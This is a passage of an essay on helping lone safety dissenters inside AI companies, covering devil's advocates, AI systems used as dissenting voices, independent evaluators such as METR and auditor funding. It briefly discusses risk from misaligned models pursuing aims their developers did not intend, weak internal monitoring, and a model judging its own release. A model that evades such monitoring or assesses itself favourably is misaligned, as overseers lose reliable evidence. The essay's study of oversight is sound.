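Research on women directors gives some support for having three safety directors rather than one. Vicki Kramer, Alison Konrad and Sumru Erkut interviewed 50 women directors, along with some chief executives and company secretaries, for a 2006 report. They concluded that colleagues often treated a lone woman as a representative of her sex, that two women had an easier time, and that with three, women's presence became normal. The study relied on people's recollections, which are weaker evidence than an experiment, and it concerned sex rather than opinion. Still, a lone safety director probably runs a similar risk, since colleagues can attribute whatever she says to her role.

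An ally can also help a dissenter hold out when the dissenter is wrong, so two mistaken people may persist together longer than either would alone. If they come from the same research group and read the same paper, they have only one piece of evidence between them, however confident they feel. Directors who share a concern for safety but learned about AI in different places are a better choice.

### Appointed critics

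A group with no real dissenter can appoint a devil's advocate to criticise its plan. The term comes from the popular name for the Catholic Church official who argued against each proposed saint.

There is decent evidence that having a devil's advocate beats having no criticism. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled experiments in which people made business decisions after reading an expert's recommendation, either alone or with a devil's advocate's critique. Those who read the critique generally decided better. A more elaborate method, in which a critic also develops a rival plan, had no clear advantage over the expert's advice alone.

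In a 1986 experiment with business students, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that groups using a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together. A leadership team that judges the method by how its meetings feel may therefore drop it even if it improves the team's decisions.

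In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who the others knew held the view she was assigned to argue. The real dissenter led people to produce more original thoughts and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates did. In a related experiment that year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more support for the view they already held.

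Schwenk and Nemeth's findings are compatible, because most of the earlier experiments compared an appointed critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an appointed critic with a sincere dissenter. Group members probably respond differently to the two because they can ask a sincere dissenter what she has seen that they haven't, whereas they know that a devil's advocate objects because the chair asked her to. A devil's advocate also risks nothing by objecting, so the others can't judge from her persistence how sure she is.

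A company should not appoint someone who really disagrees as devil's advocate, because her colleagues could then treat her objection as a performance, as happened to the resident doubters on Vietnam. Appointing someone else to criticise the release first might help her, because it breaks the unanimity before she has to speak. But after hearing the devil's advocate, the committee may feel it has considered the other side and be less patient with a real objection.

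### Letting an AI system object

Software can play the appointed critic. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested two versions with 96 people in 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", whom the researchers chose at random. The groups used text chat to discuss decisions such as whom to promote to team leader.

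In one version, an AI system joined the chat about every eight messages and questioned the emerging consensus. In the other, it also rephrased the junior's private messages and posted them as its own. The AI's regular objections were meant to hide the junior's. With an ordinary anonymous channel, the seniors would know that somebody disagreed, and in a group of four they could easily guess who.

The AI's own objections improved the atmosphere and made people more satisfied. Relaying juniors' messages without their names led the juniors to participate and dissent more, but it lowered their satisfaction and their psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without suffering for it.

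Lee and colleagues warn that relaying messages in this way may further marginalize a junior member by discounting or obscuring human dissent. The harm is probably worst when the group ignores the message. Colleagues can dismiss a machine's question more easily than a person's, and the junior member then can't defend her argument without revealing that it was hers.

The roles lasted only for the experiment, so no senior could damage a junior's career. A real research chief has more to fear from exposure and might value the disguise more. But she usually needs the others to know that she ran the failed test, since her firsthand knowledge is the best reason to listen to her.

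If an AI company uses one of its own models as the critic, that model may be judging whether it, or a closely related model, is safe to release.

Executives might instead ask several AI systems for advice. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied this with 348 people recruited online. Participants made a prediction, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, saw advice from one, three or five AI systems, and then gave a final answer. Each adviser was right 70% of the time.

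When advisers strongly agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. Small panels improved accuracy compared with one adviser, but larger ones did not improve it further.

By Condorcet's theorem, a majority of five independent advisers should have been right more often than a majority of three (84% against 78%). People got no benefit from the larger panels, possibly because the advisers weren't independent. The researchers had trained all of them on the same 500 cases. Commercial AI models also share much of their training data, so approval of a release from five of them might be little more evidence than approval from one.

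The participants had no boss or colleagues to offend, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a dissenting AI would help someone stand up to a chief executive. It does suggest that a company should show directors any minority answer from its AI advisers, not just a summary of what most of them recommended.

### What an outside adviser adds

Unlike an appointed critic, an outside adviser can have her own evidence and opinions. She might be an independent evaluator who tests the model, or a lawyer the directors hire for themselves.

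The dissenter whose five colleagues all relied on one report was left with a 79% estimate of danger. Suppose an evaluator who is right 80% of the time runs a separate test. If he finds the model dangerous, her estimate should rise to about 94%. If he finds it safe, it should fall to about 49%. Much of the value of a good adviser is that he may give her a sound reason to change her mind, so he is not simply an ally.

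A lawyer can give a dissenter a different kind of support. When OpenAI's lawyer warned Helen Toner in 2023 that she would breach her duty unless she resigned, she needed to know whether that was true. A director in that position should hear from a lawyer who does not work for the company's management. Outside advice can also be bad, and Sutskever blamed poor legal advice for part of what went wrong that weekend.

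The adviser's third advantage is that the chief executive is not her boss, but she may lose it if the chief executive chose her and can end her contract. For financial audits of companies listed in the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 addresses this problem by having a committee of independent directors hire, pay and oversee the auditor. The committee can also hire its own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. A company that changes auditors must disclose the change and any recent disagreements with the old one. AI safety evaluators have no comparable protection.

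### METR's review of Anthropic

The best recent example of outside advice is METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe.

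Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about models as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

An Anthropic employee who doubted the next release could use this. If the July models were safe because their abilities were limited, their record is a poor argument for releasing a more capable model. Without the review, she would have had to make that point herself, and colleagues could have replied that the last risk report was reassuring.

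But Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. They could catch bad reasoning in the report, though they would have missed any danger that Anthropic's own tests had missed.

Their access to unpublished material still made a difference. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they concluded that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An adviser who saw only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring.

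Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, though a right of veto can affect what people write even when nobody uses it.

### What the adviser may see and publish

Anthropic changed these terms in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

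Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. This may be the most useful term for a dissenter, because she can take a worrying result to someone outside the chain of command without first working out whether she is allowed to. Whether such sharing was allowed was the central question in OpenAI's disputed dismissals that month.

Because METR had more access, Anthropic also had more to hide, and it heavily redacted METR's November assessment. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, but outsiders had to take much of its reasoning on trust. A director with full access to the company's information could read the unredacted version, and she should ask for it before she votes.

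Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to the companies' employees and that it shares an office building with some of them.

The point about authority seems right. Giving up a veto over what METR publishes doesn't oblige Anthropic to keep giving METR access. The staffing complaint is also reasonable, since six people can't follow the work of a company with thousands of employees. The social ties seem less worrying, since METR publicly questioned in November whether Anthropic was right about its own threshold.

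### Who pays, and whether the board must answer

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better.

A field experiment supports that preference. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were higher. For a random set of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors under this system were about 80% less likely to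 report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so the source of the money may not explain the whole improvement. Judging whether an AI system is safe is harder than measuring smoke, which probably makes the problem worse for AI companies, because a flattering judgment is harder to expose than a false reading.

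More companies will soon have outside auditors. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. By that date they also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review their compliance.

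The auditors have no deadline, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract in December and still release several models before the auditor reports on any of them. The committee meeting is only an aim, and the committee could meet without answering the auditor's findings.

For a lone director, it matters most that the board has no duty to answer the auditor. If the board need not reply to an auditor's warning, the other directors can note it and move on, as they could with a warning from her. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to answer its dissenting staff in writing. An AI company's board could commit to answering its auditor in writing before the release in question. It could also let the auditor speak to the independent directors without executives present.

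### How scattered dissenters find one another

Many potential allies work in other teams or at rival companies, and a dissenter may not know they exist. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. They included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. By the next day the total had passed 1,200.

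A researcher who thought she was the only worried person in her department could now look up the names of colleagues who had signed. She couldn't look up the anonymous signatories, but they added to the count. A public list is a stronger sign than most that others will speak, and in Vincent Warther's model of boards, even a small sign can turn silence into open opposition.

Signing the statement was a mild test of willingness to dissent. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and thezvi notes that the two companies endorsed the statement. Thezvi also praises its wording for letting people sign without agreeing about how grave the risks are. A signatory will therefore probably listen to a dissenter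 but may still vote against her.

The signatories were also a small share of staff, 9.8% at Anthropic and 3.3% at OpenAI by Andrew Trask's estimate, which used LinkedIn's staff numbers. If they were spread evenly across each company, someone with ten close colleagues would have a 64% chance of finding at least one signatory among them at Anthropic and a 29% chance at OpenAI. Senior researchers signed more often than other staff, so the chances would be better in a research team and worse elsewhere.

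Mass signatures can also work against dissenters, as the OpenAI staff letter did in 2023, because a petition helps whichever side has more people willing to sign.

Objectors in a small group need a more private way to find each other. In 2012 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed information escrows, in which a trusted intermediary holds a person's allegation and passes it on only if someone else makes a matching one. Callisto, an American nonprofit, uses the idea to connect survivors of sexual assault who name the same attacker. In an AI company, an outside lawyer could hold sealed objections to a release and introduce the objectors to each other once there were two. Neither would have to approach a colleague who might support the release.

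A dissenter who hears nothing may conclude that she is alone and drop her objection, which would leave the next doubter without an ally. The lawyer should therefore set a date, some days before the vote, by which each objector learns whether a match exists. Each objector should decide beforehand what she will do if there is none.
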